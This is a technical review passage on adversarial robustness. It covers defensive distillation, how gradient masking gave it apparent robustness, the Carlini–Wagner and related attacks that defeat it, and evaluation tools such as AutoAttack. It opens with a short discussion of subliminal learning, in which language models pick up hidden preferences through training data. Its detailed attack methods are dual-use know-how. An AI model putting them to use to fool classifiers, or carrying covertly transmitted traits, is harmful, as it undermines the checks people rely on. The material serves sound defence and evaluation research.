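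Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of training that freezes a model's weights and learns a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of the addition. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training to transmit a preference for wolves, it named them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also nearly disappeared when they removed the standard opening instructions from the training examples, which lowered the rate at rank 32 to 12.9%. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models too, but OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check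 whether LoRA explains those results.

The language-model effect may have a different mechanism from the MNIST one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the language-model effect to steering vectors, which are fixed directions that training adds to a model's internal activity. In a comparable test on the MNIST network, only the constant terms in each layer could change, and the student's accuracy stayed close to 10%.

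## Defensive distillation and how it was broken

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tried to make a network harder to fool by distilling it into a student with the same architecture, a method they called defensive distillation. It left the network's architecture and running speed unchanged, reduced accuracy only slightly and required no adversarial examples during training. An OpenAI post on adversarial examples listed defensive distillation and adversarial training as the only two methods that had so far provided a significant defence.

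The method has four steps.

1. Train a network on hard labels with its softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 100.
2. Run every training image through this network, still at $T$, and store the output probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images and the new soft labels, again at $T$.
4. Deploy the second network at $T=1$.

Defensive distillation trains the teacher at the high temperature instead of the ordinary one that Hinton and colleagues used for their teacher, and this difference matters a great deal.

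### Why it was expected to work

One of the two reasons Papernot and colleagues gave concerned the dark knowledge in the labels. In their example, a network rates a badly written 7 as 60% likely to be a 7 and 40% likely to be a 1. Training on those probabilities constrains each of the student's outputs in proportion to how likely the class is. They expected the student to fit individual images less tightly and to behave more consistently on images close to them.

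The other reason concerned the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how much each output probability changes with each pixel. For a network at temperature $T$, the derivative of probability $p_i$ with respect to pixel $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

If the logits stay the same, a higher $T$ makes every entry smaller, so a small change to the image has less effect on the output. Deploying the network at $T=1$ removes the factor $1/T$. Papernot and colleagues argued that the network would keep its low sensitivity anyway, because the weights had adapted to the high temperature and no longer changed. They acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

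They also pointed out that a perfectly trained student would reproduce the first network, so the second round of training would add no robustness. They answered that real training never reaches the perfect solution, and that the student did better under attack in their experiments.

### The reported results

The main test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which is designed to change as few pixels as possible. At each step, JSMA uses gradients to find two pixels that would raise the score of the attacker's chosen class and lower the others, then sets both to an extreme value. In this test it could change at most 112 values. Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, which made 900 attacks per network.

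| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation at $T=1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation at $T=5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation at $T=20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation at $T=40$ | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| Distillation at $T=100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

A success rate of 0.45% means that four of 900 attacks succeeded. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature.

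Defensive distillation shrank the network's gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. Without distillation, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, and after distillation at $T=100$, 7,908 did. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. But their software used 32-bit arithmetic, whose smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$, so many of these gradients were small enough to round to zero or close to it.

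They also estimated how many pixels an attacker had to change. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the image to 14.08%. JSMA could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.3% of an MNIST image, so the higher average may mostly reflect that limit.

Papernot and colleagues did not expect the defence to start an arms race. They considered existing attacks approximately optimal against any network and saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the defence. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, FGSM fooled an ordinary network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at $T=100$ less than 1.5% of the time.

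### Training at a high temperature enlarges the logits

The Jacobian argument depends on the logits staying the same as $T$ rises, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that they grow. The training loss depends on the logits only through $z/T$, so a network can cancel the temperature by making its logits $T$ times larger. On MNIST, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482, or 83 times as large, for one distilled at $T=100$.

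To see the effect on the Jacobian, let $u$ be the logits that the network would have learned at $T=1$, and suppose that training at $T$ produces $z = Tu$. Substituting $Tu$ for $z$ in the earlier formula gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = p_i\left(\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l\,\frac{\partial u_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

The factor $1/T$ has gone and the probabilities are those of an ordinary network, so the network is no smoother during training than an ordinary one. At deployment, the temperature drops to 1 but the logits remain $T$ times too large, which has the same effect as running an ordinary network at a temperature of $1/T$. For $T=100$, that temperature is 0.01, which made the gradients vanish in the earlier cat photograph example.

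The table shows an example with two classes, in which an ordinary network has a margin of 5 on an image, and the margin falls by 1 for each unit of change an attacker makes in the direction that lowers it fastest.

| | Ordinary network | Trained at $T=100$, run at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 500 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.0067 | $e^{-500} \approx 10^{-217}$, stored as 0 |
| Fall in the margin per unit of change | 1 | 100 |
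| Change needed to reach the decision boundary | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying the margin by 100 does not move the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, so the distance an attacker must cover is unchanged. But the computer stores the probability of the wrong class as zero, which makes the gradient zero too. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it could have worked if the gradient had been very small instead of zero.

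A margin far below 500 is enough to produce the effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-m}$ rounds to zero once the margin $m$ is a little above 100, so at $T=100$ any image with an ordinary margin slightly above 1 is affected. The reported factor of $10^{30}$ is also easy to explain, since $e^{-m}$ shrinks by that much when the margin grows by only 69.

Deploying the student at $T=1$ also removes the uncertainty that the soft labels were supposed to teach. A student that exactly learns the label for the badly written 7 at $T=100$, with 60% on the 7 and 40% on the 1, has a logit gap of $100 \times \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 40.5$, so at $T=1$ it gives the 1 a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-18}$. The original results showed a sign of this. For CIFAR-10 at $T=20$, Papernot and colleagues reported an average confidence of 81.06%, counting every misclassified image as zero. The network classified 81.39%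 of the images correctly, so its average confidence on those images was about 99.6%.

### A repaired version of the original attack

JSMA exists in two versions, and defensive distillation stops them for different reasons. Papernot and colleagues used the version that takes gradients of the softmax outputs, which vanish in a distilled network. The earlier version takes gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it weights all logits equally. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class still has almost no chance of being predicted. Distillation makes this flaw worse because it produces larger logits.

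Carlini and Wagner changed JSMA in three ways. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax and took gradients of the resulting probabilities, which restored the gradients to a usable size. They replaced the product in JSMA's rule for choosing pixels with a difference. They also searched over single pixels instead of pairs, which made the attack much faster. The modified attack made an MNIST network distilled at $T=100$ predict the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures they tested, from 1 to 100.

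The same attack succeeded against an ordinary network 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, compared with 36.4 on the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Distillation's original advantage of 95 percentage points had disappeared, but the comparison does not prove that distillation made the network weaker.

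### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A repair to one attack leaves open whether distillation still helps against others. In their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner designed a stronger attack, commonly called the C&W attack, to find the smallest change that works. For a target class $t$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

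The first term keeps the change small. The function $f$ is positive while some other class has a higher logit than the target, and falls to zero when the target's logit matches the highest of the others. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest value that succeeds. $\kappa$ is normally zero, and a larger value makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by that amount.

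Because $f$ is computed from logits, its gradient does not vanish when the softmax probabilities saturate. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies $f$ and its gradient by 100, and dividing $c$ by 100 restores the original problem. The search for $c$ makes this adjustment and does not require the temperature.

Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on undefended networks. With random target classes on MNIST, three losses built on softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases under the method they later adopted for keeping pixels valid. Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed changes about 25% larger than the logit loss did. They traced the difference to gradients that are tiny near the original image and grow very quickly as the image approaches an adversarial one, so no single value of $c$ works well throughout. Saturation therefore weakens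 attacks on ordinary networks too, and distillation makes the problem far worse.

The attack keeps every altered pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimising over $w$, which can take any real value. It also starts from several random points near the image, in case one search gets stuck in a poor local minimum.

Carlini and Wagner adapted the method to the other two distance measures.

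- For $\ell_0$, the attack runs the $\ell_2$ version, finds the pixel that contributed least to the success, restores it and forbids any further change to it. It repeats this until the $\ell_2$ version fails, which leaves a small set of pixels that suffice.
- For $\ell_\infty$, penalising only the largest change makes the optimiser switch back and forth between pixels. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time it succeeds.

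All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, with and without distillation at $T=100$. The table gives the average size of the change to the image when the target class was chosen at random.

| Distance measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
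| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 ones, where the necessary $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes grew by about 80%. Even so, the $\ell_\infty$ change on CIFAR-10 was 0.023, or about 6 of the 256 brightness levels, which is within the usual budget of 8. The MNIST results also contradict the earlier estimate that an attacker must change 14% of the image. When the attacker could choose the easiest wrong class, changing 10 pixels (1.3% of the image) was enough on average.

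They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST with networks trained at values of $T$ from 1 to 100. JSMA again succeeded less often as $T$ rose. For the new $\ell_2$ attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was $-0.05$, so raising the temperature had not moved adversarial examples further away.

The measurements give little reason to combine defensive distillation with other defences, but some recent descriptions of it are more favourable. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Carlini's work as evidence that defensive distillation is insufficient alone and should be combined with methods such as adversarial training.

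### Simpler ways around the defence

Attackers can defeat defensive distillation without the C&W attack by using adversarial images made for another network. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks distilled at $T=50$ on MNIST and two other datasets of digits and letters. On two of the three datasets, FGSM usually returned the original image because the gradient had vanished. Against images made for another network, the distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

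They also found that the gradients reappear if the attacker aims for a particular wrong class. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explained this with the formula for the gradient at the logits, $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the label used in the loss and 0 for every other class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, the gradient is zero when the loss uses the correct label. When the loss uses the attacker's target label instead, the gradient is $-1$ at the target class and $1$ at the correct class.

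- An untargeted attack uses the correct class as the label $y$ and tries to raise the loss. The gradient is $1-1=0$ at the correct logit and $0-0=0$ at the others, so the attack has no direction.
- A targeted attack uses the target class as the label and tries to lower the loss. The gradient is $0-1=-1$ at the target logit and $1-0=1$ at the correct one, so the attack reduces the margin between them at full strength.

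In experiments with pairs of MNIST digits, a targeted version of FGSM fooled a network distilled at $T=30$, while ordinary FGSM failed. JSMA is also targeted, but half of its rule depends on lowering the correct class's probability, whose gradient vanishes.

Carlini and Wagner, however, reported that the targeted attack of Szegedy and colleagues failed on distilled networks because its gradient was zero. Differences in software may explain the disagreement. A program that rounds the target's probability to zero before taking its logarithm loses the gradient, while one that computes softmax and logarithm together keeps it. Carlini and Wagner also could not explain why FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by $T$. That failure doesn't show that the defence works, because FGSM takes only one step and stronger attacks succeeded every time.

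Katzir and Elovici concluded more broadly that blocking targeted attacks would require a network to lose its ability to learn, since training relies on the same gradients as the attacks. Their argument shows that a trainable network can't easily hide these gradients, but not that following them must lead to an adversarial example within a small perturbation budget. Adversarially trained networks keep their gradients and still resist many attacks, because the attacker must change the input more to succeed.

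Attackers can also avoid using the defended network's gradients. Papernot and several co-authors showed this themselves in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), where they trained a substitute network, crafted adversarial examples against it and used them to fool a distilled network. They called the underlying weakness gradient masking. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded more generally that transferred examples can defeat any defence that makes adversarial examples harder to find without correcting the network's errors.

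Carlini and Wagner made transfer more reliable by raising $\kappa$, so that the first network misclassified each image with high confidence. Nearly all such images transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at $\kappa = 20$, but achieving the same result from an ordinary network to a distilled one required $\kappa = 40$. Distillation thus made transfer somewhat harder without preventing it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) similarly found that defensive distillation did not significantly increase robustness to the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answers, not its gradients.

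### The defenders' revision

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that the original method had masked gradients instead of reducing the model's error. Their revision keeps $T=1$ throughout and gives the student an extra outlier class for suspicious inputs.

The first network trains on hard labels. It then processes each training image 20 times with dropout switched on. If the logits vary a lot between passes, the network is uncertain about the image. Let $\sigma(x)$ be this variance and $\sigma_{\max}$ its largest value on the training set. The student's label for image $x$ is then

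$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

and zero for every other class. With $\alpha = 0.9$, an image with half the maximum variance gets a label of 55% for the correct class and 45% for the outlier class. The student should therefore learn to reject inputs unlike those it knows. An additional penalty in the training loss was meant to help against very small changes.

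On MNIST, the revised network classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly and wrongly rejected fewer than 1%, while an undefended network classified 98.41% correctly. The undefended network misclassified 90.8% of images from a fast gradient attack, 92.2% from JSMA and 96.0% from an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. The revised network correctly classified or rejected a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA images when the $\ell_2$ size of the change was below 4. The optimisation attack still succeeded when its confidence setting $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5.

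Papernot and McDaniel also tested the revised network against attacks transferred from other networks, some undefended and some with the same defence. These fooled it about as often as direct attacks did. If masked gradients had been the main protection, the transferred attacks should have succeeded noticeably more often, so the result is reasonable evidence that the revision removed much of the masking.

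The evidence for robustness itself is weaker. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. They used only MNIST and ran the two slower attacks on fewer images. They also relied on existing attacks, although they never chose the outlier class as a target. An attacker who designed a loss around how the network rejects inputs might do better, as has happened with other defences that add a reject class.

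### What the soft labels contributed

Papernot and colleagues believed that dark knowledge caused the original gains, and they ran a control to test this. They trained an MNIST network with a form of label smoothing that gave 0.9 to the correct digit and 0.01 to each of the others. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with less than 1% after distillation. They attributed the difference to the information about classes in the teacher's probabilities. But they mention no high temperature for the control, so it seems to have differed from distillation in temperature as well, and temperature alone can stop JSMA.

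Distillation at $T=1$ changes the labels but not the temperature. In the original results, it lowered JSMA's success by about 5 percentage points on MNIST and raised it by about 5 points on CIFAR-10. This test is limited because a student may learn little from the small probabilities at $T=1$.

Katzir and Elovici ran the opposite test, training a single network on hard labels at a high temperature, with no teacher, and deploying it at $T=1$. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found it about as accurate and as resistant to attack as a defensively distilled network. They gave no detailed figures, but the result is what the saturation mechanism predicts, because high-temperature training enlarges the logits whether the labels are hard or soft.

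The procedure was also badly suited to passing on dark knowledge. Because the teacher trains at $T$, its logits grow to match, and its probabilities at $T$ are about as sharp as those of an ordinary network at $T=1$. Ordinary networks are very confident on their training images, so the student's labels were close to hard labels. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, built to the same design, ended with a training loss of 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for the correct class.

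The size of the student's logits supports this. If the labels at $T=100$ had been nearly uniform, the student could have matched them with logits of ordinary size, and its gradients would not have vanished at $T=1$. The method of Hinton and colleagues does produce nearly uniform labels. A student that matches them learns logits about as large as its teacher's, so this form of distillation should cause little masking. There is also no particular reason to expect the student to be more robust than its teacher.

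*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) tested whether distillation transfers robustness from teacher to student on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet18 teacher had 94.75% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack, and students distilled from it at $T=30$ were not robust either. When the teacher was adversarially trained, its students acquired most of its robust accuracy, even though they trained only on unaltered images. Soft labels can therefore transfer robustness, but the teacher in defensive distillation was an ordinary network that was not robust.

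Carlini and Wagner needed larger changes on CIFAR-10, and this is the only measured benefit that masking does not readily explain. They did not test whether this benefit came from the soft labels, the temperature or chance differences between training runs. Papernot and McDaniel's revision no longer relied on class similarity, since its labels are zero for every wrong digit.

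## Training at high temperature, and tests for vanished gradients

Katzir and Elovici's experiment suggested that training at a high temperature, without a teacher, was enough to produce the apparent robustness of defensive distillation. Researchers have since proposed high-temperature training as a defence by itself. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained image classifiers on hard labels at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then tested and attacked them at $T=1$. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

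| Training temperature | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05% | 0% | 27.79% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The network trained at $T=100$ is about twice as accurate under PGD as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. But the C&W attack reduced the $T=100$ network's accuracy to 37.32% within the same budget. A network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under any valid attack, so PGD overstated it by at least 57 percentage points.

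Even 37.32% is probably much too high, because this version of the C&W attack was weak. It left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy and the $T=0.1$ network with 27.79%, although PGD reduced both to zero. Carlini and Wagner's own attack had succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried, changing the images on average by less than half of what this budget allows. The rise from 19.19% to 37.32% is therefore poor evidence of robustness. For a transformer on CIFAR-100, accuracy under C&W did not rise (31.97% at $T=1$ and 31.84% at $T=100$), while accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 86.99%.

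Higher temperatures also improved accuracy on clean images, for example from 74.58% to 78.27% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 at $T=30$. Masked gradients cannot explain that gain, because measuring it involves no attack.

### Even learning or saturation

Xuan and colleagues attribute the robustness to more even learning across classes. At a low temperature, softmax gives most of the wrong-class probability to one class, so training concentrates on separating the correct class from that one. A high temperature spreads this probability more evenly, so training pushes the correct class away from all the others about equally. They found that the networks' internal features became more nearly equidistant from the wrong classes as $T$ rose. An untargeted attack follows a mixture of directions, one for each wrong class, weighted by probability. They argue that if the weights are equal, the attack has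 no clear direction to follow.

This could slow PGD down but is unlikely to stop it. An equal mixture still points towards a lower average margin. The weights are also unlikely to be equal at $T=1$ if the logits have grown with the training temperature. Training at $T=100$ would then turn margins of 5.0 and 5.1 into 500 and 510, giving the nearer class about 22,000 times the probability of the other.

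Saturation, the effect that broke defensive distillation, fits the results better. In 32-bit floating point, a wrong class's probability rounds to zero once the margin passes about 104. If training at $T$ makes the logits $T$ times larger, this happens at $T=10$ for images with an ordinary margin above 10.4, and at $T=30$ for images with one above 3.5. With a single rival class, these margins correspond to confidences of 99.997% and 97%. Many more images pass the second threshold than the first, which would explain why accuracy under PGD rose from 0.56% to 91.09% between the two temperatures.

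Xuan and colleagues state that the attack gradients are "not attenuated", because the attacks used $T=1$. But in defensive distillation, the gradients vanished because the network was trained at $T=100$ and then run at $T=1$. Xuan and colleagues later describe the gradient as small, and they show examples in which PGD hardly changed the logits of high-temperature networks. PGD moves every pixel by a full step unless the gradient at that pixel is zero, so the nearly unchanged logits suggest that many gradients were zero.

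### Targeted attacks and adversarial training

Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the high-temperature networks have no robustness to targeted attacks. This undermines the claim of untargeted robustness too, because an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can run a targeted attack on each of the nine wrong classes and needs only one to succeed. Xuan and colleagues exclude two strong untargeted attacks, DLR and FAB, arguing that these choose a target class themselves. But a threat model limits what the attacker knows and how far an image may change, so an attack that chooses its own target should still count if it fools the network. Yang's 2024 thesis on the same method, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data*, also claims robustness only against untargeted attacks.

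Xuan and colleagues also tried high temperatures in adversarial training. Their loss has one term for unaltered images, at temperature $T$, and one for adversarial images, at $T=1$. Raising $T$ from 1 to 70 increased accuracy under PGD from 42.63% to 49.16% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 85.67% to 84.28%. This may be because a high temperature shifts the emphasis of training towards adversarial images, since dividing the logits by $T$ limits the gradient of the first term to $1/T$ of its usual maximum. Reducing the weight of the first term directly would test this explanation.

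They did not run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks described below, or rescale the logits before attacking, and nobody else appears to have published either test. Dividing the logits of the $T=100$ network by 100 and repeating PGD would be the quickest check. If accuracy fell to about zero, masked gradients produced the gain. If it stayed high, and AutoAttack could not reduce it either, the network would really be harder to fool.

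### Rescaled logits in text classifiers

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran the rescaling test on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Attacks on text change words or characters. TextFooler, for example, replaces words with synonyms and checks how far the probability of the correct class falls. Saturation can stop even an attack like this, which uses no gradients, because the probability stays at almost exactly 1 after most changes.

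The table shows how accurately DeBERTa, a language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative under attack by TextFooler. The networks in the last two rows were trained with gradient normalisation, which itself makes networks overconfident.

| Network | Default attack | Attack on rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | – |
| Same network, logits enlarged after training | 54.35% | 17.82% |
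| Trained at $T=1$, normalised gradients | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| Trained at $T=200$, normalised gradients | 56.62% | 26.83% |

Enlarging the logits did not change any of the network's decisions, but it tripled accuracy under the default attack. The attacker eliminated this gain by searching for adversarial texts on a rescaled copy of the network and then submitting them to the original.

After rescaling, training at $T=200$ still gave a gain of 8 points over training at $T=1$. Raina and colleagues regard this as genuine robustness, and they also found gains of 3 to 14 points against three other attacks. But the gain varied considerably between training runs and did not appear on every dataset. On a full set of news articles, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 29.46% at $T=1$ to 23.50% at $T=20$. Raina and colleagues suggest that high temperatures help by pushing the logits further apart, but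 enlarging all the logits equally cannot move a decision boundary, so any real gain must come from some other change in what the network learned.

Wang and Lin (2025) later reported much larger gains from high-temperature training. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, they compared seven existing defences and a new variant on text classifiers, and training at about $T=10$ generally did best. On the same film reviews, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 47.84%. They used the attack's default settings and describe no rescaling. With rescaling, Raina and colleagues had measured a smaller rise at the same temperature, from 18.79% to 23.23%. The two groups trained their networks somewhat differently, but the comparison suggests that rescaling would remove most of the 38-point gain.

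### Saturating the last layer on purpose

Defensive distillation does not mask the gradients of targeted attacks. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to block these as well by adding a sigmoid or tanh function between the logits and softmax. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes every logit into the range from 0 to 1. During training the network computes $\sigma(z/T)$, with $T$ at 20 or 50, which pushes it to learn very large positive and negative logits. At deployment it computes $\sigma(z)$. The gradient of the loss at logit $k$ is then

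$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,\sigma(z_k)\,\big(1-\sigma(z_k)\big)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the label used in the loss and 0 for every other class. For large logits $\sigma(z_k)$ is almost exactly 0 or 1, so the product is close to zero whichever class the attacker aims for.

On CIFAR-10, the C&W attack succeeded 100% of the time against both an ordinary and a distilled network, but only 3.08% of the time against the sigmoid network. The C&W loss normally avoids saturation because it uses logits, but here it used the sigmoid's outputs, which had already saturated. Tuna and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients.

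An attacker who knows the network can attack the logits, before the sigmoid is applied. The sigmoid preserves their order, so this attack seeks the same misclassifications, and it has usable gradients. Tuna and colleagues tested neither this attack nor a transferred or gradient-free one, so their results do not show that adversarial examples became rarer or farther from the original inputs.

### Students distilled at different temperatures

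In *E-SMAD*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) returned to distillation as a defence. They trained a teacher at $T=20$ and distilled it into three students. In each soft label, the correct class gets the lowest temperature, and the other classes get higher ones in an order that differs between students. The aim is for the students to learn different relations between classes and so make different mistakes. The students' logits are averaged to give the final prediction.

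The table shows how often attacks fooled the ensemble on CIFAR-10. BIM is an iterated version of FGSM. Both BIM and PGD took ten steps with a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual budget.

| Students' temperatures | FGSM | BIM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | 87.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 to 19 | 63.3% | 69.9% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 20 to 29 | 34.9% | 40.5% | 88.7% | 100% |

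Raising the temperature greatly reduced the success of the weaker attacks but not that of C&W, which resembles the pattern in defensive distillation. The ensemble added little robustness. At the highest temperatures, BIM fooled a single student 41.83% of the time on average, compared with 40.5% for all three together.

Saturation may not be the whole explanation, since the teacher was also trained at $T=20$ and BIM still fooled it 99.5% of the time. Naseem and colleagues give no budget for the C&W attack, so its 100% success rate does not show how small the changes were. They acknowledge that strong attacks remain a problem.

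### Testing for masked gradients

Dividing the logits by a constant does not change the model's decisions, so it should not change robust accuracy. If accuracy under attack changes, the original attack was failing for numerical reasons. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports that multiplying the logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 markedly changed accuracy under ordinary PGD.

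The training temperature is a natural first choice for the constant. Raina and colleagues also chose the constant by fitting the network's confidence to labelled examples, or by searching for the value that made an attack most successful. The search took longer but worked better on a network with extremely soft outputs. Yu (2025) derived a scaling factor that minimises rounding errors in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, and found that a loss using this factor produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy or the C&W loss.

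A scale-invariant loss removes the need to choose a constant. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_c}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_r$ is the highest of the other logits, and $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The numerator is minus the smallest margin, so the loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the input. For logits of 5, 2 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is $(2-5)/(5-0) = -0.6$. Multiplying these logits by 100 changes neither the loss nor its gradient with respect to the pixels. The formula needs at least three classes, so it cannot replace rescaling in a two-class task such as the film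 reviews.

Restarts from random points help when the gradient is zero at the original image but not everywhere nearby. In the *E-SMAD* results, BIM and PGD used the same budget, step size and number of steps, but PGD succeeded more than twice as often at the highest temperatures. This is probably because PGD usually starts at a random point, while BIM starts at the original image. More restarts won't help much if the margin is far above the rounding threshold, because random changes rarely reduce the margin enough.

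Gradient-free attacks try changes to the input and keep the ones that work. They can find adversarial examples where the gradient is zero or misleading, but those that rely on a score need a useful one. The text attacks above failed on saturated probabilities, so an evaluator should give such an attack the logits or use one that needs only the predicted class.

Transferred attacks do not use the defended network's gradients. If examples made for an undefended network fool the defended one more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is faulty. In Raina and colleagues' experiments, the default TextFooler attack left the $T=200$ network with 56.62% accuracy, while examples transferred from a $T=1$ network left it with 46.90%. They took the 46.90% as a sign that the network resists transfer, but the direct attack on rescaled logits reduced accuracy to 26.83%. A transferred attack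 can therefore expose masking but still overestimate robust accuracy.

Increasing the perturbation budget tests whether the attack works. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image, and accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist.

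Athalye and colleagues list that failure among five warning signs of masked gradients. The other four are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, that random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and that a larger budget does not raise the success rate. The sigmoid network of Tuna and colleagues shows two of these signs on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 3 brightness levels, FGSM fooled it 4.07% of the time and the iterative BIM 2.61%. With twice that budget, FGSM fooled it 4.04% of the time.

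### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined several of these tests in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it.

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with the DLR loss, so enlarged logits do not stop it.
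- FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, without using gradients.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that this variety of attacks, and Square Attack in particular, makes it unlikely that masked gradients have inflated a result.

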